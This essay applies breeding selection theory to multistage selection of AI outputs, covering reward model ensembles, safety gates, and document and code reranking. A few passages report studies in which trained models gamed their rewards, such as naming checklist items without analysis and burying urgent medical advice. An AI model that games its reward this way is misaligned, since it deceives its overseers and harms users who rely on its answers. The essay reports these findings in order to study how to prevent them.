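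The gain also changes slowly near the best first cut. With error variance 3, keeping 80 answers for three more calls each and keeping 24 for ten more calls each both gain 1.59, which is within about 4% of the maximum. A stricter cut loses some good answers but leaves more calls for each survivor. Both effects are gradual because intensity rises slowly as the fraction kept falls, and accuracy rises slowly as calls are added.

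Studies of breeding budgets also find that gain changes little near the best allocation. *Economic optimization of full-sib test group size and genotyping effort* (2019) looked for the best number of salmon per family to put through a disease test and a slaughter test. The best numbers were 17 and 16, but moving money between the tests around that point had fairly little effect on total gain. In a plant-breeding simulation, *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* (2013) found that, on the same budget, testing 167 candidates with one field plot each gave the same gain as testing 100 candidates with two. The choice did matter when the budget was small and reading a plant's DNA cost as much as a plot, in which case the best plan was 62 candidates with three plots each.

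A developer can therefore set the first cut from rough estimates of the judge's noise. The assumption that errors are independent from one call to the next needs more care, as it does with repeated readings of signal A. If the judge made the same error every time it scored a given answer, for instance by scoring long answers too high, the six extra calls would add nothing. Both plans would then gain only 1.07, the same as judging each of the 240 answers once.

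### What the last stage should take into account

In Cochran's example, the final score includes the first call. The first signal remains useful after the weak answers are removed, because the remaining answers still differ on it and those differences help predict quality.

How much gain is lost by ignoring the earlier scores depends on which signal comes last. Suppose again that signals A and B have error variances of 3 and 1, and that a developer wants to keep one answer in sixteen from a large pool. The developer scores every answer on cheap signal A, keeps the best quarter, scores those on expensive signal B, and keeps the best quarter of the survivors. Ranking the survivors by the index of both signals gives a gain of 1.43, compared with 1.40 for ranking them by B alone. The difference is small because B is the more accurate signal, so A adds little to it.

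The difference is much larger in the reverse order. If the developer filters on B and then ranks the survivors by A alone, the gain is 1.32, compared with 1.49 if the developer ranks them by the index. A developer who ranks the survivors only by the newest score can therefore lose most of the benefit of a better, earlier signal.

With the same numbers, scoring the whole pool on both signals and selecting on the index would gain 1.49. Filtering on A first achieves 96% of that gain with a quarter of the measurements on B. The earlier figure of 1.34 for the index was for best-of-16, where the selection intensity is lower.

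### Optimum and decorrelated indices

In 1964, Young extended Cochran's approach to more stages and called the method part and whole index selection. At each stage, the breeder selects on the best index of all the traits known so far, recalculating it when new traits become available. Breeders now call this the optimum multistage index.

The difficulty is choosing the cut-offs. The first cut removes the low scores, so the survivors' scores no longer follow a normal distribution. Later indices correlate with the first, so their distributions change too. The calculation is manageable with two stages, but each further stage adds a dimension to the integral. Xu and Muir, in *Selection index updating* (1992), considered the computing time impractical beyond five stages.

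They solved this by making the indices uncorrelated. Each later index still uses all the traits recorded so far, but they chose its weights so that it has zero correlation with every earlier index. If the indices are jointly normal, zero correlation makes them independent, so the first cut doesn't change the distribution of the second index. The total gain is then the sum of the gains at each stage.

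This also gives a rule for setting the cut-offs. Let u be the cut-off at one stage and i the selection intensity there, both in standard deviations of that stage's index. Then i − u is the average survivor's lead over a candidate that only just survived. Multiplying it by the index's standard deviation, in units of expected quality, converts this lead to true quality. Keeping 1% fewer candidates at a stage raises the gain by 1% of the lead in true quality. For a fixed number of final winners, the best cut-offs therefore make that lead equal at every stage. If it were larger at one stage, the breeder could gain by being stricter there and more lenient elsewhere.

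Xu and Muir applied the method to Rhode Island Red hens, keeping 20% overall. The breeder knows a hen's age at first egg before her rate of lay, adult weight or egg size, so selection starts with age. The best plan keeps 54% of hens on age, then 37% of the survivors on an index of all four traits. Its predicted gain is 57.2 in the study's economic units, compared with 63.8 for an ordinary index applied to every hen. The breeder loses 10% of the gain but can discard 46% of the hens early. Splitting the same traits into four stages, one for each trait, reduces the gain to 52.6, and the extra stages save nothing because the breeder measures the last three traits at about the same time and cost.

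Some of the loss comes from the weight on age at first egg. Breeders want hens that mature early, so the ordinary index subtracts 0.59 for each day of age at first egg. The decorrelated index for the second stage instead adds 1.88 per day, while its other three weights stay the same. After selecting hens that mature early, the breeder must then favour the survivors that matured later, solely to keep the two indices uncorrelated.

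Even so, decorrelated stages can do much better than ordinary minimum standards, which ignore earlier measurements. *Multistage selection for genetic gain by orthogonal transformation* (Xu and Muir, 1991) describes an earlier version of the method, whose gain ranged from 87% to more than 300% of the gain from minimum standards.

Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, in *Combined Multistage Linear Genomic Selection Indices To Predict the Net Genetic Merit* (2020), compared optimum and decorrelated indices on a maize population of 247 genotypes. The aim was to raise grain yield while making plants shorter, lowering the height of their ears and bringing flowering forward. The first stage used only predictions from 195 DNA markers, which a breeder can obtain from a seedling. The second stage added field records. The table gives the predicted gains:

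| Plants kept overall | One-stage index | Optimum, two stages | Decorrelated, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.41 | 8.18 | 7.71 |
| 10% | 7.16 | 6.97 | 6.49 |
| 20% | 5.71 | 5.57 | 5.10 |
| 30% | 4.73 | 4.62 | 4.17 |

On average, the optimum index achieved 97.5% of the one-stage gain and the decorrelated index achieved 90%. Their accuracies at the second stage were 0.84 and 0.63. Over six cycles of simulated selection, the average gains were similar, at 98.6% and 91.8%. All the maize figures are theoretical predictions for these plants, calculated from estimated covariances and not tested by growing the next generation.

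As selection became milder, the decorrelated index's gain fell from 92% of the one-stage gain with 5% kept to 88% with 30% kept. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa found this counter-intuitive, but Young's 1961 results on minimum standards offer an explanation. The two decorrelated indices in the maize study had almost equal standard deviations, so they behaved like two uncorrelated traits of equal importance with a separate threshold on each. The one-stage index gained 9%, 10% and 12% more than they did when the breeder kept 5%, 10% and 20%, the same margins Young calculated for two such traits.

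The choice of index can also change which breeding plan looks best. In *Optimising multistage dairy cattle breeding schemes including genomic selection*, Börner and Reinsch (2012) searched for the best way to run a programme of 100,000 cows on at most €719,050 a year, enough to test 50 young bulls through their daughters. They tried 975 combinations of price and accuracy for a DNA test, and evaluated about 58 million plans with each type of index. The best plan found with the decorrelated index had a predicted yearly gain 2% lower on average, and at most 5.5% lower, than the best plan found with the other index.

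Although this difference was small, the best number of selection stages for bulls for the general herd often depended on the index. In 741 of the combinations, with more accurate DNA tests, two stages were always best with the optimum index, but a single stage was best with the decorrelated index in 680 of them. When Börner and Reinsch applied the best cut-offs for the optimum index to decorrelated indices, the predicted gain fell by up to 29% for the whole programme and up to 40% for one group of bulls. They advised breeders not to use decorrelated indices, because faster algorithms can now calculate the integrals directly. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa agreed, but said they knew of no quick method for optimum indices with more than two stages.

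A developer choosing among AI answers can run a simulation instead of calculating the integrals. Given the variances and covariances of the signals, a computer can generate a million artificial candidates, apply any set of cut-offs and average the quality of the selected candidates. The main advantage of decorrelated indices is that their cut-offs are easy to calculate, so that advantage matters little here.

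### Choosing cut-offs when stages differ in cost

Every call to the judge in Cochran's example costs the same. When one measurement costs much more than another, the best cut-offs also depend on prices. Xu and Muir use a simple cost formula for this. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the costs per candidate of three stages, and q₁ and q₂ are the fractions that pass the first two, then

**average cost per candidate = a₁ + a₂ × q₁ + a₃ × q₁ × q₂**

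They applied it to White Leghorn chickens, again keeping 20%. Weighing a bird costs 16.7 cents, recording its egg output for sixteen weeks costs 179 cents, and measuring its feed consumption for four weeks costs 250 cents. The table compares five plans, with gain measured in cents of economic merit.

| Plan | Cost per bird | Gain | Gain per 100 cents spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure all three traits on every bird | 445.7 | 30.97 | 6.95 |
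| Measure weight and eggs on every bird, never feed | 195.7 | 30.92 | 15.80 |
| Three stages, cut-offs chosen for gain alone | 245.7 | 30.91 | 12.58 |
| Three stages, cut-offs chosen for gain per cost | 211.1 | 28.24 | 13.38 |
| Two stages, weight then eggs, cut-offs chosen for gain per cost | 96.4 | 19.82 | 20.57 |

The largest saving comes from dropping a measurement. Measuring feed consumption accounts for more than half the total measurement cost but adds only 0.05 cents to the gain. Xu and Muir concluded that it would have to be almost free to be worth including. Before arranging signals in stages, a developer should likewise check whether the most expensive one improves the index enough to justify using it.

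How strictly the breeder should cut on weight depends on cost. If cost is ignored, the best two-stage plan discards fewer than 1% of birds on weight, because weight alone is a poor guide to overall merit. But recording eggs costs more than ten times as much as weighing, so the plan with the highest gain per dollar discards 55% of birds on weight and records eggs only for the rest. The breeder then keeps 45% of the remaining birds on an index of weight and eggs. The average cost per bird is 16.7 + 0.445 × 179, or 96.4 cents.

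That plan costs half as much as measuring weight and eggs on every bird, but it gives up 36% of the gain. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the value of the gain, which can't be judged from the ratio of gain to cost. Recording eggs on every bird costs 99 cents more per bird and adds 11 cents of merit. That looks like a loss for a farmer who keeps only the selected birds, but a breeding company sells many descendants of each one, so the added merit may repay the cost.

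Xu and Muir therefore suggest that such a company should maximize profit instead. Their profit formula multiplies the gain by the number of birds sold per selected bird. If buyers pay one extra cent for each extra cent of merit, and measurement is the only cost counted, recording eggs on every bird becomes profitable once each selected bird leads to about 45 sales. When that number is very large, as in the poultry industry, the best cut-offs are close to what they would be if measurement were free.

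The same reasoning applies to AI outputs. Extra measurement is harder to justify for an answer that one person will read once than for code that thousands of people will run. A developer who can put a value on quality should maximize the value of the gain minus the cost of measurement. A developer with a fixed budget should look for the largest gain the budget allows, as Cochran and the dairy study did.

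Either approach modifies the equal-lead rule for decorrelated indices, which says that the best cut-offs give survivors the same lead at every stage when later measurements are free. If those measurements cost money, the first cut should be stricter than the rule implies, up to the point where measuring one fewer candidate no longer saves more than the lost quality is worth.

### Equal information and equal cost

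By Cochran's theorem, staged selection cannot beat the optimal index on average quality when both have the same signals on every candidate. It ties with the index when the early cuts discard no candidate that the index would have chosen.

With the same budget, staged selection does better than a combined score when the extra accuracy in evaluating the remaining candidates outweighs the loss of good candidates at the early cuts.

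## The case for minimum standards and worst-case scores

Staged selection makes early cuts only to save money on measurement, but some developers set minimum standards because they think certain defects should disqualify an answer however good it is otherwise. A reply that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug is bad even if it is clear, friendly and complete. In a weighted sum, though, high enough scores for clarity and friendliness can make up for the dangerous dose.

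Young's finding that the index never does worse than minimum standards doesn't refute this argument, because Young measured success by a weighted sum, as Finney pointed out in 1962. A breeder may instead want to improve one trait as far as possible while keeping a low probability that certain others fall below set limits. Finney thought minimum standards might compare more favourably with the index for that goal, but the 1962 paper gives no figures.

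### When quality collapses below a limit

Cochran's theorem can accommodate Finney's goal, because expected quality need not be a weighted sum of the signals.

Suppose that safety has mean 0 and variance 1 among the answers to a prompt, and that any answer below −1 is harmful, which makes about 16% of them harmful. Helpfulness is independent of safety. A safe answer is worth its helpfulness, a harmful one costs 99 however helpful it is, and a refusal is worth 0. Let h be the helpfulness expected from the helpfulness signal, and p the probability of harm given the safety signal. Then

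**expected quality = h × (1 − p) − 99 × p**

An answer is worth returning only if its risk of harm, p, is below h / (h + 99). If h = 1, the risk must be below 1%.

If the safety signal is exact, p is always 0 or 1. The best rule then includes a strict minimum standard at −1, which no amount of helpfulness can offset. If the signal contains independent normal error, p falls gradually as the score rises, and the cut-off becomes

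**cut-off = (−1 + z × √(1 − r²)) / r²**

where r² is the reliability of the safety signal and z is 2.33 for a tolerated risk of 1%.

| Error variance of the safety signal | Cut-off when h = 1 | Share of answers above that cut-off | Cut-off when h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 84% | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.33 | 62% | −0.42 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 18% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 4.06 | 2% | 3.13 |

Noise raises the cut-off because a score just above the limit is weak evidence that the answer is safe. With error variance 1, the cut-off for h = 1 rejects nearly four in five of the safe answers. It leaves about three of sixteen candidates instead of thirteen, which cuts the selection intensity available for helpfulness from 1.67 to 0.85. A developer who wants more helpful answers may therefore gain most by improving the safety signal.

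Noise also makes the best rule more like an index. When the safety signal is exact, the required safety score is the same for every answer, but when its error variance is 3, doubling an answer's expected helpfulness lowers the required score by almost one point. The required score also depends on how bad harm is. If the loss from a harmful answer were 9 instead of 99, the tolerated risk for h = 1 would be 10%, and the required score at error variance 1 would drop from 1.29 to −0.19. So when harm is severe, a fixed standard is close to optimal if the signal is accurate, but a developer who applies the true limit to a noisy score sets the standard too low.

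### Holding one trait constant

Breeders have a compromise called the restricted index, which Kempthorne and Nordskog introduced in 1959 to hold one trait constant. Its weights maximize the gain in total merit while keeping the index's covariance with the true value of that trait at zero. Xie and Xu, in *Restricted multistage selection indices*, give the example of a poultry breeder who wants eggs to stay a medium size while everything else improves.

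The same method works for the earlier example, in which helpfulness and safety had a correlation of −0.3, so selecting on signal B raised helpfulness but lowered safety. Suppose a second signal, C, measures safety with error variance 1. The index B + 0.3 × C has zero covariance with true safety, because the 0.3 contributed by C cancels the −0.3 contributed by B. Picking the best of 16 by this index leaves average safety unchanged and raises helpfulness by 1.14, about 9% less than the 1.25 gained by selecting on B alone.

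The loss from a restriction can be much larger. Xie and Xu applied one to pigs selected in three stages, with 6% kept. Holding market score constant reduced the gain in total merit from 7.64 to 5.82. The lost improvement in market score accounts for only about a third of the difference. Most of the rest comes from slower progress in market weight, which is genetically correlated with market score.

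A restricted index controls an average, so individual candidates can still fall below the limit. In the helpfulness example, 16% of the winners on the restricted index have a true safety below −1, the same share as among unselected answers, compared with 26% when selecting on B alone. Minimum standards, however, cannot fix how much each trait's average will change, as Cerón-Rojas, Toledo and Crossa (2019) point out in *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory*. Breeders mostly care about the average of the next generation, which suits the restricted index. A user who receives one answer needs that answer to be safe, which is a reason to prefer a standard that each answer must meet.

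### Worst-case scores and penalties for disagreement

Developers who use several reward models can similarly rank answers by their lowest score. Choosing the top-ranked answer is equivalent to setting the same minimum score for every model and raising it until only one answer passes.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared this worst-case score with two alternatives. One was the mean. The other, uncertainty-weighted score subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

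**score = mean − λ × variance of the models' scores**

A reward model that greatly overrates an answer can inflate the mean. If four models score a bad answer at −1 and the fifth scores it at 9, the mean is 1 but the minimum is still −1. With λ = 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted score is −7. However, the penalty for disagreement can also lower an answer's score when one model rates it higher. An answer that scores 3 on all five models has an uncertainty-weighted score of 3. If one model's score rises to 8, the uncertainty-weighted score falls to 2, although no model scores the answer lower.

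In the experiment, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters generated the answers, and scores from a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for true quality. Coste and colleagues trained five much smaller reward models on its preference labels, using the same data but different random seeds. In one condition they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

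For reward models with 44 million parameters, the mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensemble scores all beat the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With clean labels, none of the three showed overoptimization, the point at which stronger selection on a score stops improving true quality. With noisy labels, only the mean showed it. Ensembles of four or five models did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

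The results were less clear-cut when the team used the scores to train the answering model by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards higher-scoring answers. The two cautious scores reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which reduced performance considerably.

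Much of the benefit came from using several models, since averaging their scores provided it too. The cautious scores did better than the mean where one model could be badly wrong about an answer and the others were not. When all the models make the same mistake, comparing their scores doesn't reveal it.

Later work reduced the computation this method needs. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with a separate final layer for each ensemble member, and takes the minimum of their scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) replaces the ensemble with a single reward model, trained to fit the human preference data while giving low scores to the answers that would be chosen using its scores.

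### Limits on component rewards

A threshold can also mark the point at which to stop optimizing a signal. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures as a stand-in for true quality.

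Raising either reward improved quality up to a point, which the team called a proxy point, and then reduced quality. They trained the model to reach the proxy point on both rewards and stay there, while changing as little as possible from the original GPT-2. The training procedure increased a reward's weight when the reward was too low and reduced the weight, or made it negative, when the reward was too high.

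Setting a target for each reward did better than a weighted sum with fixed weights, even though the team gave both methods ten preliminary runs to find good settings. It also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results. Targets found by studying each reward separately also gave worse results, because the two rewards were correlated and the best joint target was different. A developer therefore has to set the targets together, which requires some measurements of true quality.

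*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies a problem closer to Finney's, in which training maximizes one learned reward while keeping others above minimum levels. These minimums apply to the model's average reward, so they are closer to a restricted index than to a minimum standard on each answer.

### Gates and vetoes since 2025

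The ensembles of 2023 guarded against errors in several estimates of the same quality. Since 2025, developers have more often used thresholds to prevent a high score on one quality from making up for a low score on another.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, as described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). An answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. Borderline answers are penalized less. An answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a fully safe one that is half as helpful.

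In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse unsafe requests, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. This shows that multiplying the scores can work well in practice, but Yuan and colleagues did not compare it with a weighted sum.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this more directly. It examines a training method in which a language-model judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted sum of the criteria met. Training a small model this way on medical questions raised its score on that kind of checklist from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria, which measured whether the answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the advice to call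 the emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters of other text.

The sum rewarded this behaviour. Naming a checklist item in an answer, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, and the physicians' score after training rose to 34.9. Adding conditions that cancel a whole group, such as delaying urgent care, raised it to 36.8. Changing the weights in the sum or halving the permitted length had little effect.

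This is good evidence that adding up separate criteria caused much of the harm, but weaker evidence for strict standards. Giving partial credit within each group produced 36.3, and asking the judge for one overall score on the whole list produced 36.7, both about as good as the strict version. All three were far below the untrained model's 54.1. In writing tasks, however, the corresponding score rose by 16 points with a plain sum.

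Other recent systems add a veto to a weighted sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Huawei, labels some criteria essential. An answer earns zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise earns the weighted sum. Across three training sets, the system averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on fifteen tests of image understanding, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for rewards based only on checking the final answer. The team also changed how it checked the criteria, so the veto may explain only part of the gain. *CARE* (2026) uses a simpler veto that sets the total to zero if any rule against gaming the reward is broken.

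A veto can also remove the information that selection needs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a model stopped gaming its rewards for good behaviour once it could earn them only by also getting the answer right. It adds that if almost no attempt is right, nearly all earn zero and the model learns nothing. When the medical experiment put all the criteria into one group, all the answers within a batch received the same reward in about two thirds of batches. In reranking, such ties would force a random choice.

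Softer gates avoid some of this loss. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared ways of discouraging long answers. Multiplying the reward by a length factor is equivalent to a strict gate when the task reward is either right or wrong. With graded rewards, multiplication shortened answers and kept quality up. Strict gates at several thresholds gave lower rewards and answers that were too short.

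### How many good answers a strict rule rejects

Every extra standard gives a good answer another chance to fail by chance error. Suppose each signal is as noisy as signal A, with an independent error of variance 3, and the minimum score on each is 0. An answer whose true quality is 1 passes a single signal 72% of the time, all of five signals 19% of the time, and all of ten signals only 4% of the time.

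Ranking by the minimum always selects an answer, but it wastes information. The minimum of five such signals has an error variance of about 1.34, compared with 0.6 for their mean, so it is little more accurate than the mean of two signals. Selecting the best of 16 answers gains about 1.15 when they are ranked by the minimum and 1.40 when they are ranked by the mean.

Requiring an answer to pass all five signals is also an inefficient way to keep bad answers out. An answer whose true quality is −1 passes all five 0.2% of the time. If a selector instead averages the five scores and sets one bar at 1.26, the bad answer still passes 0.2% of the time, but the good answer passes 37% of the time, almost twice as often as it passes all five separate bars.

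These figures assume that the errors are normal and independent and that all the signals measure one quality. Assuming normal errors leaves out gross errors by a single model, which are the main reason for using the lowest score. Assuming a single quality leaves out cases like the dangerous dose, where averaging a dosage check with a friendliness score would let friendliness make up for a failed check. A developer can often address both problems by averaging the signals that measure the same quality and setting a minimum standard for that average. If gross errors are likely, using the median score is a less wasteful protection than using the lowest.

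A veto can also make sense when judges are too lenient. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while rejecting any item that at least four judges marked invalid caught 30.9% and still kept 95.5% of the valid feedback. The team needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

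Another panel might need the opposite correction. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel that judged computer code had more strict judges than lenient ones. It wrongly rejected 7.5% of correct programs in ordinary cases and 33.7% when the vote was close. Giving a minority of those judges a veto would have caused more wrongful rejections. The number of judges is also a poor guide to how much independent judgment a panel provides, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges are worth only two or three independent votes.

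A minimum standard needs more information than a ranking does. Adding the same amount to every score on a signal leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, but it can change which of them pass a fixed minimum. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a model that reads images and text, with limits of 10% each on the rates of harmful help and needless refusals. The scorer ranked answers well but put the average refusal rate at 18% when the true rate was 2%. Training therefore pushed against refusals that rarely happened, and harmful answers to new prompts fell only from 8.9% without limits to 7.6% with them. After Han corrected the scores using labelled answers, the same limits brought the rate down to 4.8%. About 200 labels for each question put to the scorer were enough to reduce its average error to about one percentage point.

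## What reranking pipelines show about cost

On a limited budget, staged selection works best when the last signal is much more accurate and much more expensive than the first. In published AI pipelines, the last signal usually costs more, but in some of them the cheaper signal is more accurate.

### Searching a document collection

Search engines have long selected in stages. Their candidates are existing documents, and true quality is relevance to the user's query. A retriever first scores the whole collection, using little computation per document. The classic retriever, BM25, scores each document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight. Newer retrievers convert every document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, ahead of time and compare it with the query's embedding. A reranker then processes the query together with each of the top documents, often about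 100, and sorts them by its own scores. The number of documents it processes is the reranking depth.

In 2011, Wang, Lin and Metzler built an early system of this kind, one that dropped documents at each stage and calculated the features that take more computation only for the documents left. Test records in Ivory's *A Hadoop toolkit for web-scale information retrieval research* show that it ranked documents about as well as AdaRank, a learned ranker without such stages. It scored 0.356 to AdaRank's 0.355 on one web collection, 0.474 to 0.474 on another, and 0.306 to 0.309 on a third.

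Language models have made the last stage much more expensive. In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents*, Apparaju and Gupta (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 models to rerank 100 documents per query from BRIGHT, a benchmark in which relevant documents often share few words with the query. The costs below include about a cent for rewriting the query.

| Reranker | Cost per query | Ranking quality (0–100) |
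|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | $0.021 | 36.5 |
| Flash | $0.045 | 39.4 |
| Flash with extra reasoning | $0.054 | 39.9 |
| Pro | $0.17 | 41.2 |

Pro costs eight times as much as Flash-Lite and ranks documents 13% better. Reranking 100 documents instead of 10 improved quality by about 20%, from 33 to 40, and cost ten times as much.

Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026), in *Rerank Before You Reason*, also found that greater reranking depth helped more than a stronger reranker. They measured the share of the needed evidence that reached the top five documents, which was 15% without reranking. A model with 120 billion parameters raised this share to 20% at depth 10 and 32% at depth 50. A model with 20 billion parameters, set to reason less, reached 25% at depth 50, more than the larger model reached at depth 10.

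Reranking also saved work when an AI agent used these documents to answer questions. With medium reasoning effort and reranking at depth 50, the agent got 58% right and took 60 seconds per question. With high effort and no reranking, it got 51% right and took 185 seconds.

The best balance between depth and accuracy depends on how much computing time is available. Elastic, a search software company, found that small rerankers scoring many documents tended to do better than large ones scoring few when time was scarce, but the large ones did better when there was more time.

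### Why reading more documents can make results worse

*Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested five rerankers on eight datasets, reranking up to 5,000 documents per query. Reranking fewer than 100 documents usually helped. With more documents, the rerankers found fewer of the relevant ones, and many did worse than the embedding retrievers alone. A 2025 revision of the paper describes the result more mildly, as a gradual decline that can eventually reduce quality.

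Such declines seem common but not typical. Elastic tested six rerankers, including its own, on documents retrieved with BM25. As more documents were reranked, quality rose and then levelled off in 73% of cases. It peaked and then fell in 20%, mostly with weaker rerankers, and fell from the start in 7%. *BRIGHT+* (2025) reports that a small reranker did worse with 100 documents than with 10 on a cleaned-up version of the BRIGHT benchmark. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) found that going from 50 documents to 100 roughly doubled the cost but added only eight known relevant matches, with no clear change in quality.

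Ordinary selection theory can explain all of these patterns if the reranker's score replaces the retriever's. Suppose a system chooses one document from 1,000, the retriever has an accuracy of 0.50, and the errors of the two scores are normal and independent. The table gives the approximate gain in relevance, in standard deviations, for rerankers of different accuracy.

| Documents reranked | Reranker accuracy 0.35 | Reranker accuracy 0.50 | Reranker accuracy 0.71 |
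|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 1.95 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.36 |
| 300 | 1.41 | 1.78 | 2.32 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.62 | 2.29 |

At depth 1 the retriever's score alone determines which document is chosen, and at depth 1,000 the reranker's score alone does. At depths in between, both scores matter, because a document needs a good retriever score to reach the reranker. Increasing the depth gives the reranker more documents to choose from but makes less use of the retriever's score. With an accurate reranker this loses little, so quality levels off, but with a weak one quality ends up lower than with no reranking.

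The remedy is to rank documents on an index that combines both scores. With two signals of accuracy 0.50, the index gains 2.05 when the system scores all 1,000 documents on both. Under these assumptions, reading more documents never reduces the index's expected gain. In *Rank-K* (2025), merging the reranker's order with the retriever's original order improved results further, which provides some support for combining the scores. The merge needed no extra model computation because the system already had both lists.

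Normal theory doesn't explain why a reranker that uses more compute should be less accurate across a whole collection than a retriever that uses less. Jacob and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in training. In one published pair of models, the developers trained the embedding model against 16,384 randomly chosen irrelevant documents at a time, but the reranker against only four. A reranker trained mostly on plausible documents may judge a shortlist well and still misjudge documents that a retriever would never have shortlisted.

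Their examples fit this explanation. For a medical query about children in Gabon, one reranker preferred a document about a mouse model of cancer and another about a combined sink and dishwasher. But a score with normally distributed errors would also make an occasional large mistake among 5,000 documents. If errors are larger on unfamiliar documents, a single accuracy figure can't describe the reranker, and theory must allow for errors that vary with the candidate. Asking GPT-4o-mini to compare twenty documents at a time gave better results, which also held up better as more documents were reranked.

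The best depth also varies from query to query. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, used a language model's relevance labels to find the best depth for each of 1,000 queries. Using those depths would have improved quality by more than 7% and cut the average depth to a fifth of the original 1,000 documents. No real system could achieve this, because choosing the depths requires the final results, and the measured gain is partly luck from picking the best of many depths. A practical rule, in which a language model first rates the retriever's top ten documents, matched the quality of full reranking at an average depth of 331, not counting the compute for the ratings. With a stronger retriever, using a depth of about 20 for every query was usually enough.

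### Testing programs and then comparing them

Unlike a document reranker, which starts with existing candidates, a code generator must spend compute to produce each one. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Scaling for Code Generation*, had a model write 16 programs for each problem. The system ran each program on the few example tests supplied with the problem and let the model repair failures for up to two rounds. It then ran the programs on new inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. To compare two groups, a language model wrote inputs meant to make their programs behave differently, then used the outputs to choose the better program.

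Sorting 16 programs into four groups cuts the number of pairs to compare from 120 to six. With GPT-4o-mini, the full procedure solved 61% of the problems, compared with 41% for a single attempt and 47% for grouping 16 programs and choosing one from the largest group. Part of the improvement came from the repairs, so the results don't show how much the staged selection contributed.

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system that narrows ten edits to three, separates the two contributions more clearly. It tests the system on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Choosing one of the ten edits at random would have solved 45.8% of the problems, and always choosing a correct edit when there was one would have solved 69.8%. The system solved 57.4%, achieving about half of the possible improvement over random choice.

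The first stage ranks the edits by how many of the ten model-written tests they pass. In the second stage, a model writes more tests to tell the top three apart and then chooses one. A simpler version, in which the model reads the edits and chooses without writing tests, did worse than the first-stage ranking alone when it was given all ten edits, but better when it was given only the top three.

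The filter therefore improved quality as well as saving money. Selection theory can explain this the same way it explains the decline in document reranking. Suppose the votes and the model's judgment each have an accuracy of 0.50 and their errors are independent. Choosing from ten edits on either signal alone gains 0.77. Keeping the three edits with the most votes and then choosing among them on the model's judgment gains about 0.89, because both signals affect the result. Choosing from all ten on an index that combines the two signals would gain 0.97. Ehrlich and colleagues did not test such an index.

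### Applying breeding costs to CodeMonkeys

CodeMonkeys has a published bill, so the breeders' cost calculation can use real prices. The run cost about $2,292 for 500 problems:

| Step | Total cost | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant files | $354 | $0.71 |
| Writing ten edits and their tests | $1,806 | $3.61 |
| Choosing among three finalists | $132 | $0.26 |

Producing an edit with its tests therefore costs about 36 cents, while judging a finalist costs about 9 cents. The system finds the relevant files once per problem, so the cost of that step doesn't depend on the number of edits or finalists.

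In breeding terms, the developer must decide how many edits to produce and how many to judge for the $3.88 per problem that remains. Suppose the test votes are as accurate as signal A (0.50) and the final judgment is as accurate as signal B (0.71), with independent errors, and that the final choice uses the best index of both. The expected gains are then:

| Plan | Cost per problem | Gain |
|---|---|---|
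| 10 edits, judge 3 (the plan used) | $3.88 | 1.07 |
| 9 edits, judge 7 | $3.87 | 1.11 |
| 8 edits, judge all 8 | $3.59 | 1.08 |

In theory, the best plan is to write nine edits and judge seven. The system kept three of ten, a much stricter cut, but this should reduce the gain by only about 4%. If both signals had an accuracy of only 0.40, the two plans would produce practically equal gains.

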